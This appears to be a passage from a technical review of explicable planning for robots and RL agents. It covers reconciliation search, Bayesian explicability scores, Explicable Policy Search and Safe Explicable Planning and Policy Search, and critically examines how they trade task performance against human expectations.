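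The distances also depend on the human's mental model, which the team had to construct. In the car study, each driver answered eight questions, and the majority answers determined the model. All 20 drivers agreed that the car should signal before changing lanes, and the team left out two questions on which opinions were divided. But the questions asked what the car *should* do, so people may have stated preferences instead of expectations. For the delivery robot, an expert wrote the human's model and gave a high cost to carrying a drink and an electronic device on one tray, because the drink might spill. This cost may also reflect a preference, since people would object to a soaked device whatever they expected the robot to do.

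With those reservations, the learned distance led to plans that new raters found more explicable. On 13 new driving problems, ten people gave the explicable plan a higher score than the lowest-cost plan every time. In six of the 13, the explicable plan cost no more, so the planner would have chosen it at any positive λ, and the value of λ could matter only in the other seven. On eight new delivery problems, nine people again favoured the explicable plans, all of which cost more because the robot made separate trips for drinks and devices. The raters were not asked whether the extra trips were worth it.

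### Reconciliation search

In their short published version, Kulkarni and colleagues define an explicable plan as one that minimises task cost plus inexplicability, with no visible weight between the two. Their algorithm, *reconciliation search*, does something else. It looks for the most explicable plan whose cost stays below a fixed maximum, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Start a list of unfinished plans with the empty plan at the initial state.
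2. Take the plan with the best learned score so far off the list. If it reaches the goal, store it as a candidate.
3. Otherwise extend it by each action that the agent's model allows, and drop every extension whose total cost exceeds the maximum.
4. Score each remaining extension by comparing it with a plan that reaches the same state in the human's mental model, and add it to the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty, then return the candidate with the best score.

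The search cannot stop at its first candidate, because a plan it finishes later may score higher. For example, the plan of the car that signals too late has a perfect score after three sideways moves, and the late signal reduces it to 3/4. Another plan might open with an odd action and continue with seven ordinary ones. Its score starts at 0, climbs to 1/2 and then 2/3, and ends at 7/8. The search finishes the late-signalling plan first, because that plan never scores below 3/4 while the better plan begins at 0.

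Task cost doesn't cause this problem because it never falls as a plan gets longer. A planner looking for the lowest-cost plan can therefore discard any partial plan that already costs more than a finished one. The distance, by contrast, can fall again, so reconciliation search has to examine every loop-free plan up to the maximum cost, and the number of these plans can grow very quickly as the maximum rises. It is an *anytime* method, meaning that a user can interrupt it and take the best plan found so far, but it may then miss a better one.

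The maximum cost affects which plan is chosen, as well as computing time. If the delivery robot from the earlier example may take at most 16 minutes, the direct corridor is too slow and the mixed route is the most expected plan left, although no λ selects it. In the car tests, the team set the maximum high so that the search would cover the most explicable plans. The good ratings therefore come from tests in which expectations had almost complete priority over cost.

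A designer who prefers a weighted sum can use the same search and choose the candidate with the lowest cost + λ × distance. The best sum found so far then serves as the maximum cost, because the distance is never negative and a plan that costs more than that sum cannot improve on it. At λ = 1, the detour has a sum of 18, so the search can ignore every plan that takes longer than 18 minutes.

### Scoring a plan by its probability

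The Bayesian account needs no ratings, because it derives a plan's score from an assumption about how the observer reasons. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, again score a plan by how much of her belief in her models of the robot survives it. If she has a single model, Bayes' rule gives the score of a plan π:

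explicability of π = pL(π) / [pL(π) + (1 − p)u]

Here p is her initial confidence in the model, L(π) is the probability of the plan if the model is right, and u is the small probability of each plan if she does not understand the robot. A common choice is to make L(π) proportional to e^(−βc′(π)), where c′(π) is the plan's cost in her mental model and β measures how strictly she expects the robot to choose low-cost plans. At β = 0 every plan is equally likely, which amounts to not understanding the robot. As β approaches infinity, all the probability goes to the optimal plans, and explicability becomes binary.

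Suppose the supervisor believes that the direct corridor takes 5 minutes, the mixed route 8 and the detour 10. She considers only these routes, and her initial confidence in her model is 0.9. With β = 0.5 per minute, the explicability of the three routes is 0.95, 0.82 and 0.63. With β = 1, it is 0.96, 0.56 and 0.15. If the planner uses one minus this score as the distance, it switches from the detour to the direct corridor at a weight of about 25 minutes per unit when β = 0.5 and about 10 when β = 1. A planner with λ fixed at 15 therefore takes the detour for the more lenient observer (β = 0.5) and the direct corridor for the stricter one (β = 1). Estimating β is part of measuring the distance, but an error in β can change the route just as an error in λ can.

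The account also implies that a plan is equally explicable whether it fits one of the observer's models or several. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with an office robot. One group of 32 people saw a route that could still lead to coffee or mail, and another group of 31 saw a route that could only lead to coffee. Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.2 in the first group and 1.9 in the second (p = 0.4). The result fits the claim, but a modest real difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

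Like the methods based on ratings, the Bayesian account does not specify λ. The designer can decide how much the observer's doubts count at each step of the plan, but Sreedharan and colleagues' definition of explicable behaviour does not include task cost in the quantity to minimise. Their general framework allows for action costs, but whoever applies it must decide how to weigh them against the observer's doubts.

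### What an error in the distance does to the chosen plan

All these distances are estimates. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues note that the robot does not know which plan a person actually has in mind, so it uses the closest expected plan as a substitute. If the learned distance is off by at most ε for every plan, a planner with a fixed λ can choose a plan whose true weighted sum is up to 2λε above the best one. This worst case occurs when the learned distance is ε too low for the chosen plan and ε too high for the best plan. The same error can therefore put the chosen plan further above the best one when λ is high.

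For the delivery robot at λ = 1, the true sums are 18 for the detour and 19 for the direct corridor. If the learned distance is 9 instead of 8 for the detour and 0.5 instead of 1 for the corridor, the estimated sums become 19 and 18.5. The robot then takes the corridor and arrives 8 minutes later than it should. At λ = 0.5, the robot still takes the detour despite the same errors, because the estimated sums are 14.5 for the detour and 18.25 for the corridor.

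The reported fits give some idea of how large such errors are. An R² of 75 per cent means that the typical error is half as large as the typical spread of the ratings, and at 90 per cent it is still almost a third. The experiments with people mostly tested whether the chosen plan scores better than the lowest-cost plan, which is an easier test. To find the most explicable plan under a cost limit, a robot only needs to rank plans correctly. To use a weighted sum, it must also estimate how much the plans differ, because the planner compares that difference with minutes.

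Optimisation makes matters worse because the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated sum, which favours plans whose distance the model underestimates. Searching through thousands of plans makes it more likely to find one. A random forest predicts by averaging scores from its training data, so it cannot give a bizarre plan a worse score than the worst plan that people rated. If that bizarre plan has a low cost, the robot may choose it. A designer can check for this problem by having new people rate the plans that the planner picks and comparing their ratings with the predictions.

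If every distance is wrong by the same factor, a designer who adjusts λ while watching the robot may correct the error without noticing. But no value of λ can correct distances that are too large for some plans and too small for others.

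## Tuning the weight by hand in reinforcement learning

Measuring the distance between two plans is of little use when a robot cannot be sure where its actions will lead. For example, a drone in gusty wind flies a slightly different path every time, and the person watching it also expects a range of paths. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) extended explicable planning to such cases. Its agent uses *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions, receives a reward for each and gradually improves its policy. The agent does not know at first how its actions will turn out, and its positions and speeds can vary continuously.

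The agent looks for the policy that maximises

average return + λ × explicability score

The score is the negative of the expectation distance, so it is zero when the agent behaves exactly as the person expects and negative otherwise. Gong and Zhang call λ the "reconciliation factor" and set it by hand. They chose a weighted sum to stay consistent with earlier work and keep the mathematics simple.

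### Comparing two ranges of behaviour

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The agent's policy and the real effects of its actions together give every trajectory τ a probability p(τ). The observer's mental model gives it another probability q(τ), which depends on the policy she expects and on what she believes the actions do. Gong and Zhang measure the distance between the two with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

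D(p‖q) = the average of log [p(τ) / q(τ)] over the trajectories the agent produces

The ratio p/q is how many times more likely a trajectory is in reality than the observer believes. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. It is large if the agent often does things she considers unlikely.

Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the delivery robot will take the direct corridor, a 20 per cent chance that it will take the mixed route and a 10 per cent chance that it will take the detour. If the robot always takes the detour, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 with natural logarithms. If it always takes the direct corridor, the divergence is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. The divergence is zero only if the robot takes each route as often as she expects.

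The divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Here the average runs over what the agent does, so doing something unlikely raises the divergence much more than leaving out something likely. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, notes that minimising the divergence in this direction favours finding one peak of the target probabilities over matching all of them. If the corridor split around a courtyard into two equally likely branches, a robot that always went left would have a divergence of only 0.69. If it always took a route that the supervisor gave a 1 in 1,000 chance, the divergence would be 6.9, and if she thought the route impossible, it would be infinite. Gong and Zhang avoid the infinite case by assuming that the observer is "noisily rational", meaning that she expects sensible behaviour but leaves some chance for everything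 else.

A robot that always takes the direct corridor never does anything the supervisor finds unlikely, so it is debatable whether its divergence should be above zero. Gong and Zhang argue that a trajectory should lower the score if it appears either more or less often than the observer expects. That makes sense for the drone, because she expects its path to wobble and might find a perfectly straight flight odd. Their argument is weaker for the robot if the 70 per cent only expresses her uncertainty about which route it uses, and she would be content to see it use the same one every day.

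Using probabilities also changes what λ does. In the earlier version of the delivery example, the robot switched abruptly from the detour to the direct corridor as λ rose. If it can pick each route with any probability it likes, the best probability for a route is proportional to q × e^(−cost/λ), where λ is in minutes per unit of divergence:

| λ | Detour (10 min) | Mixed (15 min) | Direct (18 min) |
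|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 23% | 45% |
| 20 | 14% | 21% | 65% |

The robot now shifts gradually towards the supervisor's expectations and takes the mixed route on some trips. However, no value of λ makes the mixed route its most common choice, so a supervisor who wants that compromise every time still cannot get it.

### Turning the divergence into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, whereas the divergence scores whole trajectories. To bridge the gap, Gong and Zhang write the probability of a trajectory as a product. It is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s and the probability P(s′|s, a) that this leads to the next state s′. The observer's version has the same form, with her expected policy π_H and her believed effects P_H. Taking logarithms turns the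 products into sums, and the starting state drops out because both versions share it:

−D(p‖q) = the average of the sum over steps of [log P_H + log π_H − log P − log π]

The agent can estimate P from experience, and it knows its own policy π. It does not know P_H or π_H. It could try to learn both from the person's feedback, but Gong and Zhang consider that impractical because there would be too much to estimate. Since the formula uses only the sum of the two logarithms, they replace that sum with a single function, the *surrogate reward* u:

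u(s, a) = log P_H(s′|s, a) + log π_H(a|s)

A step has a high surrogate reward if the person expects both the action and its result. The surrogate reward can therefore be low either because the agent did something unexpected or because an expected action had a result the person did not foresee.

The other two terms, −log P and −log π, are *entropies* on average. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. It is zero for a certain outcome and log 4, or about 1.39, for four equally likely ones. With H_P for the entropy of the action's outcome and H_π for the entropy of the agent's choice of action, the agent maximises the average of the sum over steps t of

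γᵗ × [r + λ × (u + H_P + H_π)]

where r is the task reward. This is an approximation, because the discount factor γ did not appear in the divergence.

The derivation has another gap, because the formula for u contains the next state s′ but u takes only the current state and action as inputs. This doesn't matter if every action has one certain outcome. If outcomes are uncertain, u gives the same reward to two trajectories that differ only in where the last action led, even if the observer finds one much likelier than the other. Gong and Zhang's claim that a surrogate reward can reproduce the expected trajectory probabilities exactly therefore does not hold in general for the noisy worlds the method is meant for. The gap matters less in practice than in theory, because an average over the possible next states would be enough for choosing a policy.

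The policy entropy H_π rewards the agent for varying its actions. Without it, the agent would always take the action with the highest combined reward. Standard reinforcement learning methods often include the same term to encourage exploration, but here it follows from the aim of matching a range of behaviour.

The environment entropy H_P is a more unusual term. According to Gong and Zhang, it draws the agent towards parts of the world where outcomes are more random, because the choice of action matters less there and the trajectory is more likely to look as expected even if the agent's policy does not. Looking at H_P on its own could be misleading, because in the exact formula it only removes a penalty that a random place would otherwise carry. Suppose that on a patch of rough ground the robot ends up in one of four places with equal probability, and the observer knows this. The surrogate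 reward then contains log(1/4), or −1.39, for each step on the patch, and H_P adds 1.39. The two cancel, so they give the robot no reason to seek out the rough ground or avoid it. The remaining penalty is for places where the observer is wrong about what will happen.

### Asking which clip is more expected

To learn u, the agent shows people pairs of short clips from its own trajectories and asks which clip is more expected. Gong and Zhang adapted this from an established method of learning rewards from people's preferences, in which the question is which clip is *better*. They assume that the probability of choosing clip 1 is

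e^(U₁) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂))

where U₁ and U₂ are the sums of the surrogate reward over the steps in each clip. If U₁ is higher by 1, people should choose clip 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and if the sums are equal, they should split evenly. A neural network represents u, and training adjusts it to make the answers that people actually gave as probable as possible.

The whole procedure is a loop:

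1. The agent acts in its environment and stores what happens.
2. A second neural network uses this record to learn how actions turn out, which provides H_P.
3. People compare pairs of clips, and the program favours pairs whose answer it is least sure of.
4. The program updates u with the new answers.
5. The agent improves its policy with the combined reward, then returns to step 1.

Comparisons alone do not completely determine u. If the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the surrogate reward of every step does not change any of the predicted answers. Gong and Zhang note that finding the one correct function could require comparing all pairs of trajectories, which is not feasible, so they normalise the learned rewards instead, rescaling them to a standard range.

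In the derivation, u is a logarithm of probability, so a difference of 1 in u has a fixed meaning. Normalisation removes that meaning, so λ has to set the scale of u as well as express how much expectations matter. If the rescaling makes u five times smaller, making λ five times larger restores the balance between u and the task reward, but it also makes the two entropies five times too strong, because the rescaling doesn't change them.

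On the rough ground, for example, a rescaled surrogate reward might contain −0.28 instead of −1.39, while H_P still adds 1.39. The robot would earn a bonus of 1.11λ for every step there. A single λ cannot correct both the balance between task and expectations and the balance between u and the entropies. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) also criticise the trial and error that these mismatched scales require, and replace λ with a limit on performance loss.

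### Four simulated navigation tasks

Gong and Zhang first tested the method on four navigation tasks. The agent moves across an area of 7 by 7 units, with some random error in each move. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 100 for falling into a pit and one for each step. It also earns reward for moving towards the goal.

A program, rather than people, answered the questions about which clip was more expected, using a false belief that the researchers had built in. In domains 1 and 2, the simulated observer thinks the agent moves less reliably near the pit and so risks falling in, although the agent moves equally reliably everywhere. In domains 3 and 4, an icy road and a sandy road lead to the goal. The observer believes that the agent slips on ice and copes well with sand. In fact, the agent copes well with ice, but it easily gets stuck on sand in domain 3 and crosses sand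 more slowly in domain 4.

The researchers compared explicable policy search with three other methods. A task-only agent learned from just the task reward, and an expectation-only agent learned from just the comparisons. The third method, *policy shaping*, learned one policy from the reward and another from the comparisons, then multiplied their probabilities.

Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand for each domain, settling on values between 2.0 and 2.8. They chose these values to show how the agent's behaviour could differ from that of the other methods, not to satisfy any observer. Their appendix shows the agent's paths for values from 0 to 3. Low values produced paths close to the task-only agent's, and high values produced paths closer to what the simulated observer expected. The paths are drawn without their returns, so readers can't tell how much each increase in λ reduced task performance.

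In domains 1 and 2, the explicable agent took a detour around the pit, while the task-only agent took the shortest path. Domains 3 and 4 show the trade-off most clearly. The observer expects the sandy road in both, but the explicable agent took it only in domain 4 and chose the icy road in domain 3.

Gong and Zhang describe this as an intelligent reconciliation of task and expectations, but an ordinary weighted sum is enough to explain it. In domain 4, taking the sandy road lowered the explicable agent's return by about one point. In domain 3, an agent that gets stuck on sand can lose far more, and the policy-shaping agent, which did get stuck, averaged −179. The same λ can therefore make the sandy road the better choice in domain 4 and the worse one in domain 3. The explicability score may also have discouraged the agent from using the sand in domain 3, because the observer expects it to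 drive across the sand without getting stuck. Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand between 2.0 and 2.8 and do not say which value they used in which domain. This weakens the comparison a little, though the range is narrow.

Policy shaping failed in domain 3 because multiplying two opposed policies cancels out their preferences. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both products are 0.09, and the combined policy picks at random. A weighted sum avoids this because it accounts for how much the choice matters to the task.

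The average results over 100 runs were as follows:

| Domain | Return, explicable agent | Return, task-only agent | "Explicability", explicable agent | "Explicability", task-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.53 | 97.46 | 94.87 | 92.57 |
| 2 | 94.07 | 95.65 | 92.10 | 91.00 |
| 3 | 96.80 | 94.47 | 94.72 | 91.88 |
| 4 | 92.37 | 93.27 | 92.17 | 90.77 |

The explicable agent lost between one and two per cent of the return in domains 1, 2 and 4. In domain 3 it did better than the task-only agent, which should not happen if the task-only agent has learned the best policy. Either the task-only agent had not finished learning, or it lost some return to the randomness that its learning method rewards. It fell short by 2.3 points, more than the explicable agent lost in any other domain, so differences between training runs could also explain the explicable agent's losses.

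A bigger problem is that most of the "explicability" scores are above 90, although Gong and Zhang say that they calculated them from the negative divergence, which cannot be above zero. For all four methods in all four domains, the score is at most 5 points below the average return. This is true even of the policy-shaping agent that got stuck in domain 3, which had a return of −178.76 and an "explicability" of −181.46. The scores must consist mostly of task return, so they do not support the claim that the explicable agent was the most explicable of the four.

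One possible explanation is that the column shows the return plus a weighted explicability score, so subtracting the return would leave only the penalty for unexpected behaviour. For the explicable agent, this penalty would be 0.66, 1.97, 2.08 and 0.20 in the four domains, always smaller than the task-only agent's. But the expectation-only agent's penalty would be 0.03 in domains 3 and 4, so the explicable agent would no longer come first there. Gong's dissertation, *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (2022), does not settle the matter, because its table of explicability scores repeats the table of returns number for number. The evidence from these four domains therefore consists mainly of the drawn paths, which do look closer to the simulated observer's expectations.

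In a further test, Gong and Zhang found that when the simulated observer's model was correct, the explicable agent took the same routes as the task-only agent and earned a similar return. In this case, a positive λ does little to reduce the return, because the expected behaviour is also the best behaviour.

### A driving study with people

The second experiment used a simulated self-driving car on a highway. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the self-driving car can brake, steer into another lane, accelerate or do nothing. On a sleety road, braking works poorly and steering away is better. Gong and Zhang expected people to overlook this because most of their driving experience comes from ordinary roads.

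They recruited 15 people online to train the system and excluded one who failed an attention check. The participants watched the car brake on a normal road and then chose the clip that showed how they expected it to brake in sleet. Of the remaining 14, 12 expected it to slow down effectively. This is good evidence that people held the false belief the study needed, but weaker evidence of why they held it, since they had just watched the car brake well and may have relied on that clip instead of their memories of driving.

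The same participants also rated the importance of four aspects of driving from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the ratings as weights in the task reward. Distance to the car in front had the highest average (4.57), followed by staying in lane (3.78), average speed (3.42) and speed relative to nearby cars (3.28). Like other stated importance weights, these ratings probably don't reflect how much is at stake.

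With λ = 2.0, the explicable car first braked, as people expected, and then steered into the other lane. The task-only car steered at once. The expectation-only car braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. Gong and Zhang report average returns of 11.0 for the explicable car, 11.9 for the task-only car and 9.6 for the expectation-only car. Following expectations part of the way therefore lowered the return by about 8 per cent. The expectation-only car shows why they oppose replacing the designer's reward with even a perfect estimate of the person's: someone who is wrong about the road can expect behaviour that would injure her.

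New participants then learned that the road was sleety, watched all three cars and rated each from 1 to 10. Gong and Zhang obtained 11 valid responses:

| Car | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Expectation-only | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| Task-only | 5.0 | 2.3 |

They report a significant difference among the three cars (F(2, 30) = 3.665, p = 0.037). They used a one-way analysis of variance, which assumes that all ratings are independent, but the 33 ratings came from 11 people who each rated all three cars. A test designed for repeated ratings would have had 20 degrees of freedom for error instead of 30. Its p-value could be higher or lower, depending on how much people who rated one car highly also rated the others highly. Gong's dissertation gives 15 valid raters, with the same averages and standard deviations, but the 30 degrees of freedom fit 11 raters.

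The test also compares all three cars at once, so it does not show which of them differ. A rough calculation from the published figures, again treating the ratings as independent, gives a standard error of about 1.0 for the difference between any two cars. On that basis, the explicable car's 2.6-point lead over the task-only car is fairly convincing, but its 1.7-point lead over the expectation-only car could be due to chance.

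Another uncertainty is whether the study measured expectations or preferences. The method requires people to say which clip is more expected, but Gong and Zhang write in their appendix that they asked the driving participants for their "preferred behavior". They also interpret the final ratings as showing which car people most preferred. The abstract of an earlier version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, likewise describes the trade-off as between optimal behaviour and human preferences. People may have liked the car that braked and then changed lanes because it looked careful, regardless of what they had expected it to do.

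Gong and Zhang noticed that the ratings contradict the task reward, which was highest for the task-only car. They take this as further evidence that people misjudged the slippery road. But the reward may also be wrong. Knox and colleagues propose re-examining a reward formula when it ranks behaviour differently from the people it serves, and four importance ratings may leave out something that passengers care about, such as a calm response to danger. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show that 2.0 is a good value for λ, because people saw the explicable car at only one setting.

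### A weight that changes with the situation

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that λ needs a different value for each application, and they leave automatic tuning to future work. Their method assumes that people form expectations in a noisily rational way and don't change their beliefs as they watch, and they note that either assumption may fail. A passenger who has felt the car slide once will probably stop expecting it to brake normally, and the surrogate reward learned from her earlier answers will then be out of date. The method also treats the person only as an observer, not as someone who works alongside the agent.

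Their most direct suggestion about the trade-off is to let λ depend on the state. A delivery robot might follow expectations closely in a busy corridor and hardly at all in an empty storeroom, where nobody is watching. With a fixed λ, it would give up task reward for familiar behaviour at the same rate in both places.

Gong proposes tying λ to how far the agent's model and the human's mental model differ in each state, but does not say whether λ should rise or fall as the difference grows. Arguably λ should be higher where the models differ most, because surprises are most likely there. But following the person's expectations can also be most dangerous in those states, as on the sleety road, which favours a lower λ. The surrogate reward alone cannot settle this, because it combines the actions the person expects and the outcomes she believes they will have in a single number. A low value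 could mean that she is wrong about the road or merely that she expected a different manoeuvre.

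## Replacing the weight with a limit on performance loss

Instead of choosing λ, a designer can decide how much task performance the agent may lose and have it be as explicable as possible within that *performance limit*. The limit can be a ceiling on task cost or a floor on task return. With a ceiling B, the planner looks for the plan π that minimises

expectation distance of π, subject to cost(π) ≤ B

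Reconciliation search already works this way. For the delivery robot, the ceiling determines the route as follows:

| Ceiling (minutes) | Routes within the ceiling | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | None | None |
| 10 to just under 15 | Detour | Detour |
| 15 to just under 18 | Detour, mixed | Mixed |
| 18 or more | All three | Direct |

Any ceiling from 15 to just under 18 minutes selects the mixed route, which no λ selects. A ceiling can select any Pareto-optimal plan if the designer sets it at that plan's cost. No other plan within the ceiling can then have a smaller distance, because it would be better on one aim without being worse on the other.

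A limit also makes the unit of distance irrelevant, because the planner only has to rank the routes by distance. Counting small movements instead of whole actions would leave the table unchanged.

The drawback is that the planner ignores differences in time below the ceiling. Suppose the building has a fourth route that takes 15.9 minutes, with a distance of 4.9. With a ceiling of 16, the robot takes this route instead of the mixed one, adding 0.9 minutes to reduce the distance by 0.1 units. Few supervisors would accept that rate of 9 minutes per unit. The planner may even choose the slower of two equally expected plans, unless the designer adds a rule that breaks ties in favor of the faster one.

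### Safe Explicable Planning

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, applied a performance limit to Markov decision processes because they were concerned that a weighted sum could lead to unsafe behaviour. In their example, a robot hands a box to a person and can put it down in either of two places. The person expects it to use the nearer one, but the robot might knock over a cup there. If the cup is empty, this hardly matters, but if it holds water, the spill could cause an electric shock. The person may not notice whether the cup holds water, so a robot that gives her expectations too much weight would use the nearer place either way.

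Their method accepts a policy only if

return of the policy ≥ δ × return of the optimal policy

where the designer chooses the bound δ, a number above 0 and at most 1. The agent's model determines both returns. Among the policies that pass, the agent looks for the one with the highest return in the human's mental model. This assumes that the observer is rational, so that she expects a policy more if it would earn more by her own understanding of the robot.

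Each policy therefore needs two evaluations. Suppose the delivery robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per minute. In the robot's own model, the detour, the mixed route and the direct corridor have returns of 90, 85 and 82. With δ = 0.94, the floor is 84.6, which excludes the direct corridor. In the supervisor's model, the three routes take 10, 8 and 5 minutes, so their returns are 90, 92 and 95. Of the two remaining routes, the mixed one has the higher return in her model, so the robot takes it.

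The two models must share states and actions, but they may differ in their rewards, discount factors and effects of actions. These differences rule out the usual methods for constrained decision processes. One such method, linear programming, solves for how often the agent takes each action in each state. The same policy produces different frequencies in the two models, so one set of frequencies can't be used for both the objective and the limit.

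Hanni and colleagues require the bound to hold from every state, because a robot may start anywhere. Good performance early in a run therefore cannot make up for a large loss later. The requirement also means there may be no single best policy. Suppose the bound allows one slow but expected stretch, either before a junction or after it. A robot that starts in the mailroom may look more natural with the slow stretch before the junction, but a robot that starts at the junction benefits only from the one after it. The method therefore returns a *Pareto set*, from which someone still has to pick a policy. A permitted policy belongs to the set unless another permitted policy does at least as well from every starting state and better from at least one. All returns in this comparison come from the human's model, so the set describes a trade-off between starting states, not between the robot's performance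 and human expectations.

### Searching through policies

Even a small problem with 20 states and four possible actions in each has about 1.1 trillion policies. Hanni and colleagues first remove actions that cannot be part of any permitted policy. If the best return from a state is 90 and δ is 0.94, they discard any action that would bring the return below 84.6 even if the agent behaved optimally afterwards.

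Their exact search then starts from the optimal policy in the agent's model and changes the action in one state at a time, always to one that is no better for the task. They prove that no change raises the return from any state. So once a policy breaks the bound, every policy the search would derive from it does too, and the search can skip them. Reconciliation search can't skip plans this way, because the distance of an unfinished plan can fall again. Starting from the optimal policy in the human's model and improving it until it meets the bound would be simpler, but it could miss members of the Pareto set.

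A second, greedy search finds only one member of the set. It raises the return in the human's model step by step and stops when it can't raise it further without violating the bound.

For larger problems, Hanni and colleagues group similar states and make the agent take the same action throughout a group. In one test, on a grid of 4 by 100 cells along the edge of a cliff, they sorted the ordinary cells into 10 groups by features such as distance from the cliff. With four possible actions, that leaves about a million policies. The restriction may exclude the best policy, and they call this approximation preliminary. They also acknowledge that large problems can still have too many policies for both searches.

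### What the planning tests showed

In the cliff tests, the agent moves as intended with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is, so it never slips off the edge. The simulated observer believes that the agent moves as intended with a probability of only 0.7 and may veer to either side, so walking along the edge looks dangerous to her. Another test used a 5-by-5-cell cave with two gold coins and a moving monster. The agent's moves are reliable there, but the observer thinks they are not and considers it risky to go near the monster. Hanni and colleagues report that their methods produced the intended behaviour in these tests and that removing actions beforehand reduced the computation.

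They also had a physical robot fetch a napkin for a person at a dining table. A vase of water restricted the robot's arms, so the best plan under its own model was to leave the napkin beside the vase, far from the person. The person expected it next to her plate. The robot would certainly knock over the vase if it reached straight past it, but it could first try to move the vase, with a 5 per cent chance of tipping it over. The team ran the experiment with δ at 0.85 and 0.80, and its photographs show the napkin next to the plate and the vase still standing.

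These tests show that the searches can find policies that meet a bound and score well in a given model of the observer. The researchers wrote that model themselves, so the tests don't show whether people would find the behaviour more expected.

They also show less about safety than the name suggests. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour has a low return, but behaviour with a small chance of a serious accident can still have a high average return. Suppose a variant of the 10-minute detour has a 1 per cent chance of an accident with a 500-point penalty. Its average return is 85, the same as the harmless mixed route's, and both pass the bound of 0.94.

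### Safe Explicable Policy Search

The team's later method, *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, sets separate limits for safety and works with reinforcement learning, so the agent's positions and movements can vary continuously. Hanni and colleagues illustrate the need for more than one limit with a car joining a motorway. The car would save energy by slowing down and waiting for a large gap, but its passenger expects it to merge as fast as it can. A minimum distance from other cars would prevent the most dangerous merges. The car might still waste energy by accelerating and braking hard to reach a small gap, so it also needs a limit on performance loss.

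They give two arguments against using λ here. The first, which is fair, is that the task reward and the explicability score are on different scales. Engineers can't tell much from a value such as λ = 2 about how much either aim matters, so they have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

Their second argument is that a weighted sum cannot guarantee that the agent will do its task at all, because a high enough explicability score can compensate for a poor task return. This is true of explicable policy search, but not of every weighted sum. If a plan has the lowest weighted sum, its performance loss relative to the optimal plan is at most λ times the optimal plan's expectation distance. With λ = 1 and a distance of 8 for the detour, the delivery robot can lose at most 8 minutes. A weight therefore implies a limit whenever the distance has a known maximum, but the divergence that Gong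 and Zhang use has no such maximum.

The new method removes λ and solves a constrained problem:

maximise the average return in the surrogate reward u
subject to average task return ≥ d₀
and average safety cost ≤ dᵢ for each kind of danger i

The floor d₀ replaces λ. Each safety cost has its own upper limit, so a designer can forbid frequent collisions without assuming that collisions lower the task return.

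Hanni and colleagues also drop the two entropies, because keeping them would require more scaling parameters. Without them, the agent favours the single most expected course of action that it can carry out, rather than trying to reproduce the whole range of behaviour that the observer expects. For the supervisor who gives the three routes probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, always taking the direct corridor scores log 0.7, or −0.36, while taking each route as often as she expects scores −0.80 on average. This measure is an improvement on the divergence if she would be happy to see the same route every day.

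Dropping the entropies leaves the surrogate reward's penalty on every step over random ground, but removes the outcome entropy that cancelled it. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid that ground even when nothing on it would surprise the observer.

The two methods from this team also evaluate behaviour differently. Safe Explicable Planning calculates a policy's return in the world as the observer imagines it, whereas Safe Explicable Policy Search adds up the surrogate reward in the real world. If a passenger expects a car to brake well on a sleety road, the first method scores the smooth stop she imagines, while the second scores the stop the car actually makes, including any unexpected slide.

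### How the agent learns within the limits

The agent's policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its parameters in small steps. Hanni and colleagues adapted *constrained policy optimization*, an existing method designed to keep within the limits during learning as well as afterwards. At each step, the program estimates three directions in which it could change the parameters: g raises the surrogate reward fastest, b₀ raises the task return fastest and b₁ raises the safety cost fastest. If the current policy meets both limits, the update is

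new parameters = old parameters + step size × H⁻¹(g + ν₀b₀ − ν₁b₁)

The matrix H measures how much changing the parameters would alter the agent's behaviour, and the step size keeps that alteration small. The program recalculates the *Lagrange multipliers* ν₀ and ν₁ at every step, and each is zero when its limit does not restrict the step. If neither limit does, the agent simply becomes more explicable.

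An imprecise step can still take the policy outside a limit. The program then ignores explicability for a while and changes the parameters to reduce the violation. If the policy is outside both limits, the program combines the two corrections.

The original method could handle only one constraint, so the team derived a formula for two. The team also tried a general-purpose solver, but it was too slow. The formula gets more complicated with each additional constraint, and the team leaves the effect of this to future work.

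### Tests of the learning method

The September 2025 version of the paper by Hanni and colleagues averages its simulation results over three training runs. A later, undated version on the laboratory's website uses eight. In all the tests, the researchers assumed that the agent already had an accurate surrogate reward, and no people judged the behaviour.

In the first simulation, *PointGoal*, an agent has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulated user does not know about the hazards but believes that some boxes are fragile. An agent trained only on the task pushed a box aside to take the shortest path. An agent trained only on the user's expectations avoided the boxes but crossed the hazards. An agent that combined both rewards with λ = 2, which Hanni and colleagues describe as the best value, did the same. Only the agent with limits avoided both the boxes and the hazards.

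This comparison supports safety limits but doesn't show that a floor on task return is better than a weight. The three other agents received no information about the hazards, so no choice of λ could have taught them to stay away. They also used a different learning algorithm. Hanni and colleagues report that the agent with limits did better on the task than the agent trained only on the task, so part of the difference probably comes from how the agents were trained.

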